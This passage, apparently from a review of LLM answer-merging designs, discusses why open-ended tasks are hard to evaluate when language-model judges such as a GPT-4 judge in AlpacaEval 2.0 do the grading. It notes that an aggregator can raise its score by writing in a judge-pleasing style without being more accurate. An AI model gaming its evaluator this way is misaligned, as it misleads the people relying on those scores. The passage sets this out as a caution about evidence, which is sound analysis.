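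Open-ended tasks also make the designs harder to evaluate. Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the usual answer options, and every model failed on 12.7% of them, but a panel of five language models graded the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 likewise measures the preferences of a GPT-4 judge. An aggregator can score higher by writing in a style the judge rates highly, without giving more accurate answers, so the evidence for merging drafts is weaker on these tasks than on ones with known answers.
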